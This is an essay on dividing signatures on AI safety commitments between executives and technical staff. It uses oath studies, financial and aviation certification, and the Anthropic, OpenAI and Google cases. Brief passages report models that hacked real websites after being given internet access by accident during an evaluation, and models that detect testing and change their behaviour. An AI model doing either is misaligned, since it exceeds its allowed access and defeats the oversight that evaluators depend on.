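The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut their emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it. This is evidence against assuming that technical staff will refuse a bad order. The real Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers, as McNamara and colleagues point out, but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

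The 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards were less willing than the others to write the software, and none said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real scandals might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. However, the comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may already be more careful.

The study was small enough that it could have missed small effects, and it measured what people said they would do. It is also a weak test of whether signing affects behaviour, because participants read the code but did not promise to follow it. In the announcement by the researchers' university (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called keeping the code up to date "admirable" but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

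Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested actual promises on a much larger scale. The published version, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025), reports that the 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States were recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their earnings, which the researchers taxed at 35% for the Red Cross. They could keep more by reporting less, and lying had no repercussions, as Young noted for the British Psychological Society. Most participants first agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths by ticking a box or retyping the words, while a control group took no oath.

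People who took an oath declared 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% in the control group. Ten of the 21 oaths raised the share declared by a statistically significant 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath reduced the share of people who under-reported from 31.3% to 18.5% and nearly halved the tax lost.

That oath was a plain promise to be honest when reporting final income from the sorting task. Oaths that appealed to honour, good character or the trust of fellow citizens did much less. Zickfeld and colleagues think specific wording helps because it leaves less room for excuses. But after they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the longer or more specific oaths was significantly better than a basic promise of honesty. The best oath raised compliance by 12.6 points when people retyped it and by 5.0 when they only ticked a box.

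These participants were alone, and they could lie only for their own benefit. The average tax bill was about 24 pence, and the chance to cheat came within minutes of the oath. An engineer at an AI company might have to act on the promise a year after signing, with a manager and a whole team waiting for the release, and could lose a job by keeping it. An oath might have much less effect under that pressure, or it might have more if colleagues knew who had signed and a licensing board could punish a breach. Neither experiment shows which is more likely, because neither included an employer with power over the participants, and Zickfeld and colleagues leave open how long an oath's effect lasts.

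The results on wording are still useful to anyone drafting a pledge for technical staff. The "Hinton Oath" begins with a promise to use one's skills to improve human life, and an engineer under pressure could persuade themselves that almost any product does that. The same engineer would find it harder to make excuses after signing a statement that they had run every test on a list and reported all the results.

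## The case for both, each signing for a different thing

People who want both leaders and technical staff to sign think each group should sign only for what it controls or knows. Leaders would sign for the promise and for the staff, money and time needed to keep it, and technical staff would sign for the facts. For example, an engineer can truthfully sign that they ran every test on a list, but cannot promise that the company will wait for the results.

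On this view, neither signature can replace the other. A chief executive who means to hold back dangerous models will still release one if the tests wrongly suggest it is safe, and accurate tests won't stop a dangerous release if the chief executive ignores them.

The two signatures also differ in that one covers the future and the other the past. Leaders promise what the company will do next year, and they may change their minds. Technical staff describe work they have already done, so they are in a good position to know whether the statement is true when they sign it. A researcher who would not guarantee an employer's future conduct might be willing to sign a statement about last week's test results.

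Finance and aviation have divided signatures between leaders and specialists for years, though they draw the line in different places.

### Company accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, two of the country's largest companies. The chief executives of both denied knowing about the false figures. The act made that defence harder by requiring the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report. Each of them states that:

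- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement;
- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results;
- they and the other signatory are responsible for the company's controls, the procedures that catch errors and bring important information to the top, and have evaluated whether these work;
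- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in them.

The words "as far as they know" do not apply to the responsibility for controls, so an executive who honestly missed a wrong figure is still responsible for the system that should have caught it. Another section of the act requires a shorter certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

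At companies that use sub-certifications, the finance department sends a form at the end of the quarter to the people who run each unit's books. The controller of a Brazilian subsidiary, for example, might sign that its figures are complete, that its controls worked and that the controller knows of no fraud, and list any exceptions. A regional finance head reads the forms from several countries and signs another. Senior staff then decide whether any exception requires a correction or a disclosure before the two top executives sign.

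The act does not require sub-certifications. Companies write their own forms and usually keep them internal, so the public sees only the two top executives' signatures. Researchers disagree about how much investors valued those signatures. Signing a sub-certification may affect whether an employee later reports wrongdoing.

Sub-certifications are useful mainly because they change what executives can truthfully sign. If the Brazilian controller writes that a large sale looks suspicious, a chief executive who receives the form can no longer certify that the accounts are right "as far as I know" without dealing with it. An AI company could similarly have its testers sign for their results and list their doubts before the chief executive signed anything about the model. But an outside auditor also checks a listed company's accounts, whereas often nobody outside an AI company repeats its tests.

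### Two signatures on one statement

The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state, requires two people to sign a company's annual cybersecurity filing: its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer, the specialist in charge of protecting its systems. The filing, due by 15 April, must either certify that the company materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. A company that did not materially comply must also list the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures.

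When the rule began in 2017, one signature from the chair of the board or a senior officer was enough. The department added the joint signature in a November 2023 amendment. The company must also have documents that show it complied, and keep them for five years.

The joint signature gives the security officer some power, because the chief executive cannot certify compliance alone. If the security officer refuses to sign, the company has to admit to its regulator that it did not comply, or miss the deadline. Few technical specialists in other industries have that kind of power over a chief executive.

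But both people sign the same statement. The form does not separate the security officer's knowledge of the systems from the chief executive's responsibility for the budget. If the company is found not to have encrypted its customers' data, the chief executive can blame the security officer for not checking, and the security officer can blame the chief executive for not paying for encryption. New York's rule is therefore good evidence that a regulator can require a specialist to sign beside the chief executive, but it does not make each sign for something different.

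British guidance gives the specialist a more traditional role, which is to inform the directors, who own the risk. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* recommends that organisations define who owns cyber risk among both their executives and their non-executive directors, and that boards hold regular discussions with the chief information security officer.

### Releasing an aircraft

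Aircraft maintenance divides these responsibilities most clearly. Under European rules, a company that maintains airliners must have an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can pay for all its maintenance work and do it to the required standard. The manager signs a statement in the company's manual committing the company to follow its approved procedures. The manager needs only a basic understanding of the regulations, not an engineering licence.

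A licensed engineer authorised by the company, rather than the manager, must sign the certificate of release to service that allows a particular aircraft to fly. The engineer first verifies that the work the customer ordered was done properly and that no known problem endangers the flight. After a major overhaul, which may involve dozens of people, licensed mechanical and electronics specialists confirm that the tasks in their areas are complete, and another licensed engineer then signs the release for the whole aircraft.

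The engineer who signs an aircraft's release vouches for the work on its brakes, while the accountable manager is responsible for whether the hangar will have enough mechanics next year. If an airline wants its aircraft back before the brakes are ready, the manager cannot sign the release in the engineer's place unless the manager is also a licensed and authorised engineer.

The engineer checks the brakes against an approved manual that gives the permitted wear in millimetres. AI companies have no such manual, so they would find it hard to copy the engineer's full power over release. They could more easily copy the division of work, because a tester can sign for which tests took place and what the results were, even when people disagree about how much risk those results imply.

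### The European Union's four responsibilities

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides responsibility for the most capable models among several people. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities, and a company must describe in its safety framework how it has assigned them.

The first is oversight of how the company manages risk. This belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent body such as a council. Ownership, meaning responsibility for managing the risks, belongs to the executives whose work creates them. The code gives the head of research and the head of product as examples. These executives pass narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products.

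At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, which includes risk assessments. In a large company, that executive must not also run research or product development, because someone who needs a model to succeed may be too willing to find it safe. The head of internal audit, or someone similar, provides assurance, which means telling the overseers whether the company's risk processes are adequate, with support from an audit team and, where appropriate, outside help. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single director.

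A related measure requires the company's leadership to monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matches the view that leaders should answer for resources.

The code fits the rest of the view less well. None of the four has to sign anything under Measure 8.1, and the most junior people it mentions are managers. The executive in charge of monitoring is responsible for risk assessments, but Measure 8.1 gives no role to the researchers who run the tests. A separate measure on culture suggests giving risk assessors enough independence to reach an unbiased result. A company could follow Measure 8.1 and still send its board a risk assessment that no tester had approved.

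Companies could easily add technical signatures. The monitoring executive could require each test team to sign for its results, and the head of audit could check that the signed results match the final report. The European Commission lets companies design their own approval procedures, so a company could do this without waiting for a new version of the code.

### Who approves what at Anthropic and OpenAI

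Anthropic's arrangements come closer to two kinds of signature. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Under it, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report in one case, when the decision relies heavily on the danger from other developers' models.

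The experts do not approve the final text, so if the chief executive and the officer softened a conclusion, the policy would not require the person who reached it to agree. The internal feedback provides some protection, because the board and the trust would see colleagues' written objections. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, and some of them may notice the change, but they have no power to withhold a signature.

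The approval by the chief executive and the officer also covers two questions at once. Whether an assessment is adequate is largely technical, while whether to release a model also depends on what the company is prepared to risk. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains both kinds of judgement and uses "we" for both. It presents test results suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was far from able to automate research fully. It also concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because the company's position lets it do other useful things. A tester could sign for the test results, but the leaders should sign for the claim about society, which a tester might reasonably refuse to endorse.

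The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would be easier to divide. Its argument about misalignment, the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions, consists of eight numbered claims, several with numbered parts. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Different experts could sign for different claims, and readers could see if nobody was willing to sign for one.

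Anthropic has found that directors are poorly placed to approve technical details. Before October 2024, its policy required the board to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board still approves them after consulting the trust.

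The four approvals needed in the special case are less independent than they look. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. So the chief executive approves the report once in that role and helps to approve it again as a director, and the trust has chosen most of the other people who approve it. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their approval is probably the most independent of the four.

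In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. An outside review is compulsory if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing, so none of them can block a review alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August edition, and thought it should request one next time.

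In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz had earlier described the approvals as "veto points" and counted them among the commitments most likely to matter. But he also thought the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. No signature requirement in a policy can protect it from the people allowed to rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, a promise that the research group GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

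Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release and must provide the resources to carry out the framework. This makes it very clear who answers for a release and the budget behind it. Anthropic spreads the decision among more people and has its Responsible Scaling Officer oversee whether the work has enough resources, although the chief executive presumably has more control over the budget.

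OpenAI could still ask the members of its Safety Advisory Group to sign a statement that the evidence given to the chief executive is accurate and complete. If they refused, the chief executive could release the model anyway, but without their signatures. Anthropic could ask its experts to do the same. Neither company would have to give technical staff a veto to have them sign.

### An example with seven sentences

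Suppose a company promises not to release its next model until it has tested whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The test has 300 tasks, and the company will run each one ten times. A single signature under the promise would cover several claims that no one person could make honestly. Divided up, the document might look like this:

| Sentence | Who signs | When |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not release the model until the test is complete and we have reviewed the results." | Chief executive, after a board resolution | When the company makes the promise |
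| "The test team will have six researchers, enough computing power and four weeks." | Chief executive | When the company makes the promise |
| "The 300 tasks cover the main steps we know of, except those listed here." | Researcher who designed the test | Before the test |
| "We ran every task ten times and have reported all the results." | Lead tester | After the test |
| "These records are complete, and I have attached every objection from the team." | Head of safety | After the test |
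| "The version we are releasing is the version the team tested." | Engineer in charge of the release | Just before release |
| "I have read the results and objections, and I accept the remaining risk for the company." | Chief executive | Just before release |

In the third week, a rival releases a better model and the chief executive wants to launch immediately. The testers have finished only 210 of the 300 tasks, so the lead tester cannot truthfully sign that they ran them all. The chief executive can wait, break the promise by releasing without the signature, or pressure the tester to lie. The board could also repeal the promise. The company can still release the model early, but it can't then honestly claim to have completed the process. Outsiders would notice the missing signature only if the company published the document or a regulator could demand it.

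Suppose the chief executive provides three researchers instead of the promised six, and they have time to run each task only once. The lead tester can change the sentence to "we ran every task once" and sign it. An investigator can later see that the tester reported the shortcut and that the chief executive didn't provide the promised staff. With one signature for everything, the investigator would have to work this out from emails and people's memories.

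The statements people sign need careful wording, because honest testers make mistakes. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models were accidentally given internet access. They hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. A tester who had signed that the models were isolated would have been wrong without lying. It would have been safer to sign that the team had checked particular network settings on a particular date, which is less reassuring but which the tester could know was true.

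Some statements also fall between fact and decision. If the company's limit is a score of 20% and the model scores 19%, the tester can sign for the score. But a more skilled tester might have gotten 25% from the same model, and the chief executive needs to know how likely that is before accepting the risk. The best available answer is an expert opinion, which technical staff could sign as their own, with a range and their reasons. They should not have to present it as a measurement. The division between the two kinds of signature becomes less clear as more of a company's decisions rest on such opinions.

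### When everyone signs, who is responsible?

The main objection to shared signatures is that they can leave nobody responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame someone else, and it may be hard to show that any one of them caused the resulting harm. Signatures can make this worse. A chief executive who sees that five technical staff have signed a commitment may sign it without reading it, and the five may be less careful because they expect the chief executive to read it.

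Elon Musk has said that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz, who thought the idea was crazy if true. Mowshowitz agreed that the people who make models more capable should also take responsibility for safety, but wanted a department whose job it was. If everyone at a company signs a pledge to keep its models safe, nobody can tell from the pledge who should have noticed a particular fault.

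Supporters of divided signatures reply that each signature must cover a separate fact or decision, with one name beside it. The release engineer in the example answers for whether the company shipped the version it had tested. If it shipped another one, the test designer is not responsible, and the engineer cannot blame the chief executive, who never signed for that. On this argument, five people who sign separate sentences are easier to hold responsible than two who sign the same one, which is a reason to prefer the aircraft model to New York's.

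The reply works only if the sentences are precise and somebody checks for gaps between them. The unsafe design change at the Hyatt Regency was missed because of such a gap. A company that divided up its AI tests and worded each team's statement carefully, but did nothing more, could repeat the engineers' mistake. Each team might sign truthfully for its own work while nobody tested for a dangerous capability that no team had been assigned.

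That is why the head of safety in the example signs that the records are complete, much as one engineer releases the whole aircraft after the specialists have signed for their parts. The head of safety must be able to understand the individual tests and have the standing to send the chief executive an unfinished file. They would also need access to every team's results, because they could not honestly sign if they had seen only summaries.

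## Whether promises made at the top are kept

Executives and board members have the power to keep a company's promises, but they do not always use it. Researchers and journalists have compared some of their older public promises with what the companies did next. The best-studied example comes from outside AI.

### The 181 chief executives

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation, replacing an older policy that put shareholders first. The 181 chief executives who signed it committed to run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. Like most AI safety commitments, the statement was voluntary and loosely worded, and keeping it might sometimes have cost money.

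For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to the press offices of 173 companies and asked who was the most senior decision-maker to approve signing the statement. Of the 48 companies (28%) that gave a usable answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not, and one said the board had.

Boards normally vote on major decisions, such as a large acquisition or a change of strategy. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore concluded that the chief executives had not expected the statement to change much. The low response rate is a weakness, but a company whose board had voted would probably have said so.

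Two years later, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for changes in more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had joined at the start. Many companies had updated their governance guidelines, which tell directors what to aim for, but almost none had changed the wording on the company's purpose, and most of the updated guidelines still put shareholders first. The companies also kept paying directors in ways that rewarded them for serving shareholders, and tied none of that pay to the welfare of anyone else.

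Shareholders at 26 of the companies filed proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed them, and most argued that joining the statement had required no change. Citigroup, for example, said that the statement "memorializes the Company's current practices and policies" (Colvin, 2021, *America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises*).

The Roundtable told Colvin that the study's thesis was "deeply flawed". Its spokeswoman said the signatories believed companies could not reward shareholders for long without investing in other stakeholders, and that this view did not require changing bylaws or guidelines. The reply is partly convincing, since a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its bylaws. But if the signatories thought they were already doing what they promised, the statement was a poor test of whether a chief executive can make a company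 do something difficult.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, looked at conduct instead of documents and reached a more favourable conclusion. Companies that had signed the 2019 statement were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher ratings for their treatment of employees and communities, which improved further in the following years. Their share prices rose relative to other companies' when the statement came out, although Dammann and Lawrence warn that this result may be a statistical artefact.

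The signatories' ratings were already higher in 2019, however. Companies that treated people well may have been more willing to sign, in which case the signature identified better companies but did not improve them. Dammann and Lawrence argue that investors could learn something from the statement about what the chief executives believed. They do not claim that it created any enforceable duty. The two pairs of researchers disagree about whether the signatures were informative, but neither found that a chief executive's signature forced a company to do anything it would otherwise have avoided.

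### How AI companies score

In the most detailed test of AI promises, Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, such as running an outside red-teaming exercise or having a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each one if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was meeting it. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

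The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing. They did much worse on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit the individual scores.)

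These scores measure published evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well and kept quiet about it would have scored zero. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. The scores also cannot show how much the companies would have done without promising anything.

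Wang and colleagues compared companies but did not look at who had spoken for them. A rough comparison is possible for the seven that went to the White House in July 2023. The three that sent chief executives (Anthropic, Inflection and Amazon) averaged 61%, and the four that sent presidents or heads of global affairs averaged 75%. Nearly all of the difference comes from Inflection, which scored 37% and had lost its chief executive by the time it was scored. Without it, the companies that sent chief executives averaged 73%. Seven companies are far too few to settle the question, but there is no sign here that companies with more senior representatives kept their promises better.

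A commitment may be more likely to survive if the board can check on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They count three companies as having board-level oversight of risk. On that measure, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% because their frameworks let the board or one of its committees overrule management or make the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no committee assigned to risk. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

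The frameworks had other weaknesses that matter when senior leaders sign them. Seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role, and most did not clearly identify the executive responsible for each risk. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Outsiders have little other evidence, but these figures describe what the companies wrote, and a company's board may be more watchful than its framework suggests.

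Stelling and colleagues also noticed promises becoming weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It gave no clear reason for the changes, which would have been hard to notice without a copy of the February version.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, reported a similar trend in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the best overall grade, a C+.

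The institute has long wanted much stronger action on AI, and several reviewers share its concerns, so the grades may be harsher than another panel's. Mistral, which failed, complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. Judging whether a company has removed a pledge involves much less opinion than judging whether it deserves a C, and Anthropic has itself described the change.

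### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips, and AI researchers can do few large experiments without it. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, an outside commentary that was sceptical of the team's research plan, still called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

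The team's leaders were also unusually senior. Jan Leike was the head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member. If seniority were enough to get a promise kept, this one would probably have been kept.

OpenAI did not keep the promise, according to six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a finding by *The New Yorker* that the team had received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing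 power, on its oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant:

- 20 units in each of the four years;
- 5 units a year, which add up to 20;
- 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

A team that received 1 or 2 units in its first year would have had a clear complaint under either of the first two readings, but under the last one OpenAI could have said it was still on schedule. A promise with a number in it can sound precise and still let executives delay nearly all of what they promised.

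Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five of the sources said the team then found it harder to get chips, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for them. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, when Sutskever was still a director. If that source is right, even a board member at the head of the team could not get the promise kept.

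Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into its four-year promise, and the company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

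That may have been a reasonable change of research strategy, but OpenAI had not announced that it was reducing the promise. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people began to leave and talk. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources' accounts agree on the main point, and Leike's public complaint supports them.

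The case partly supports the argument for senior signatures, since it shows how little researchers can do without the people who control the budget. It also shows that the right senior person has to sign, and that the commitment has to cover something others can count. If Murati or Altman had signed a promise to give the team a certain number of chips by 1 October 2023, the team would have known on 2 October whether the company had kept it.

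None of this affected the score of 83% that Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, because the computing pledge was not one of the White House commitments. One of the five points that OpenAI missed required published evidence that a trust and safety team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic openly withdrew a promise. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and that it would pause if the danger from its models grew faster than its safeguards improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" of this kind.

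GovAI explains that the first version included an exception letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

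On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise to pause. The old policy had presented protecting model weights from theft by governments as a later step for Anthropic. Version 3.0 made it a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept all its existing safeguards and began to publish the Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

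Anthropic's rules require the board to approve any change to the policy, including this one. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise despite having the protection that supporters of senior signatures recommend.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.

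The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, a model that required such security could have forced Anthropic to stop for years while others continued. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

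GovAI notes that the old promise also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest, particularly if the people who approve them would suffer from a pause.

Anthropic also reports a success. The policy required stronger safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company built them, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and put them in place in May 2025. Anthropic says that the policy prompted this work and that the cost was reasonable. The same leaders thus kept a part of the policy that they could afford and withdrew another part before it could become very expensive.

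Critics, including Mowshowitz, argued that Anthropic's employees had told outsiders the promise was firm, even though the company had reserved the right to change its policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees said that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were and had never meant that they could not move.

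Critics also say that these assurances led some people to worry less about Anthropic, or to feel better about working there, because they believed it would stop if necessary. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from this belief and did little to correct it. He also argues that breaking the promise will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

Researchers vouched for a promise that only the board could guarantee, and outsiders believed them partly because the researchers knew the work. Technical staff who signed the pause promise would also have been unable to guarantee it. Their signatures might have persuaded more people without making the company any more likely to pause.

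Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. GovAI's researchers disliked the new version at first but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought a pause was likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

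GovAI also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed any model above a set level of capability. These would have burdened the company far less than a pause, so the board would have had less reason to repeal them. But they would have done less to stop a dangerous model.

### Law and outside audit

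Some people conclude from cases like these that it hardly matters who signs. They think competition will lead companies to weaken any promise they can cancel by themselves, unless a law or an outside auditor prevents it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had called Anthropic's policy empty from the start, and said after the change that people should stop being surprised.

Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without regulation. They have an interest in saying so, because it excuses them from acting alone. But if they are right, a chief executive who signs a promise to pause does not expect to be able to keep it.

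Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes the sceptical case more systematically. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American rules for medical devices, and judged voluntary commitments by AI companies to have the weakest design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but the test for accountability is useful. It requires that outsiders can see what a company does, and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

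OpenAI's computing promise failed at the start because nobody outside could see how many chips the team had. Anthropic did better by publishing its change and explaining it at length, but no outside body could block the change or penalise the company. American medical regulators can order a recall or withdraw a device's authorisation, whatever the manufacturer's board has decided.

New laws give companies some reason to keep their safety promises. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for violating it, but each company still writes its own framework. If the law lets a board replace a strict promise with a weaker one, it does not solve the problem Anthropic's critics complain about. To solve it, a law would have to set minimum safeguards, or at least make a company justify a weaker promise to a regulator before the change took effect.

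Outside audits are also less independent than they sound. Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a report without checking whether its conclusion was correct. None of the twelve companies in their study promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Companies also usually choose their own reviewers.

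Even an independent auditor would find some promises much easier to check than others. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so full access to a model may not reveal how dangerous it is. Anthropic's difficulty with its biology tests also suggests that an auditor asked whether a model's risks are acceptable might end up as uncertain as the company.

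Promises about resources are easier to check. An auditor could have compared OpenAI's records of chip use with the 20% it had promised every quarter, if the company had first said how to calculate that share. An auditor could also count the people on a safety team or check that a test ran for four weeks before a release. Executives and directors are also best placed to make these promises. The sceptics are right that nobody should rely on an executive's signature alone, but regulators enforcing a law that required outside checks would still need to know which executive had promised the chips.

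## Whether staff can hold a company to a promise

Engineers and researchers cannot promise anything in their company's name, but they may be able to hurt the company if it breaks a promise. They can refuse to do the work, resign, or complain to customers and journalists. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because companies needed them and there were too few to go around. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes the remark and describes several cases in which staff had already put pressure on their employers, the best known at Google.

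### Google's pledge on weapons

In March 2018, news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help the military find targets. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, but in June they announced they would not renew the contract. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also published AI Principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October, Google dropped out of bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

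This is the best evidence that technical staff can obtain a safety commitment, since none of the 3,000 needed authority to bind Google. But they did not stop the military from using AI this way, because Project Maven continued without Google. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Palantir now sells the system, and the US military has used it to choose targets in Iran.

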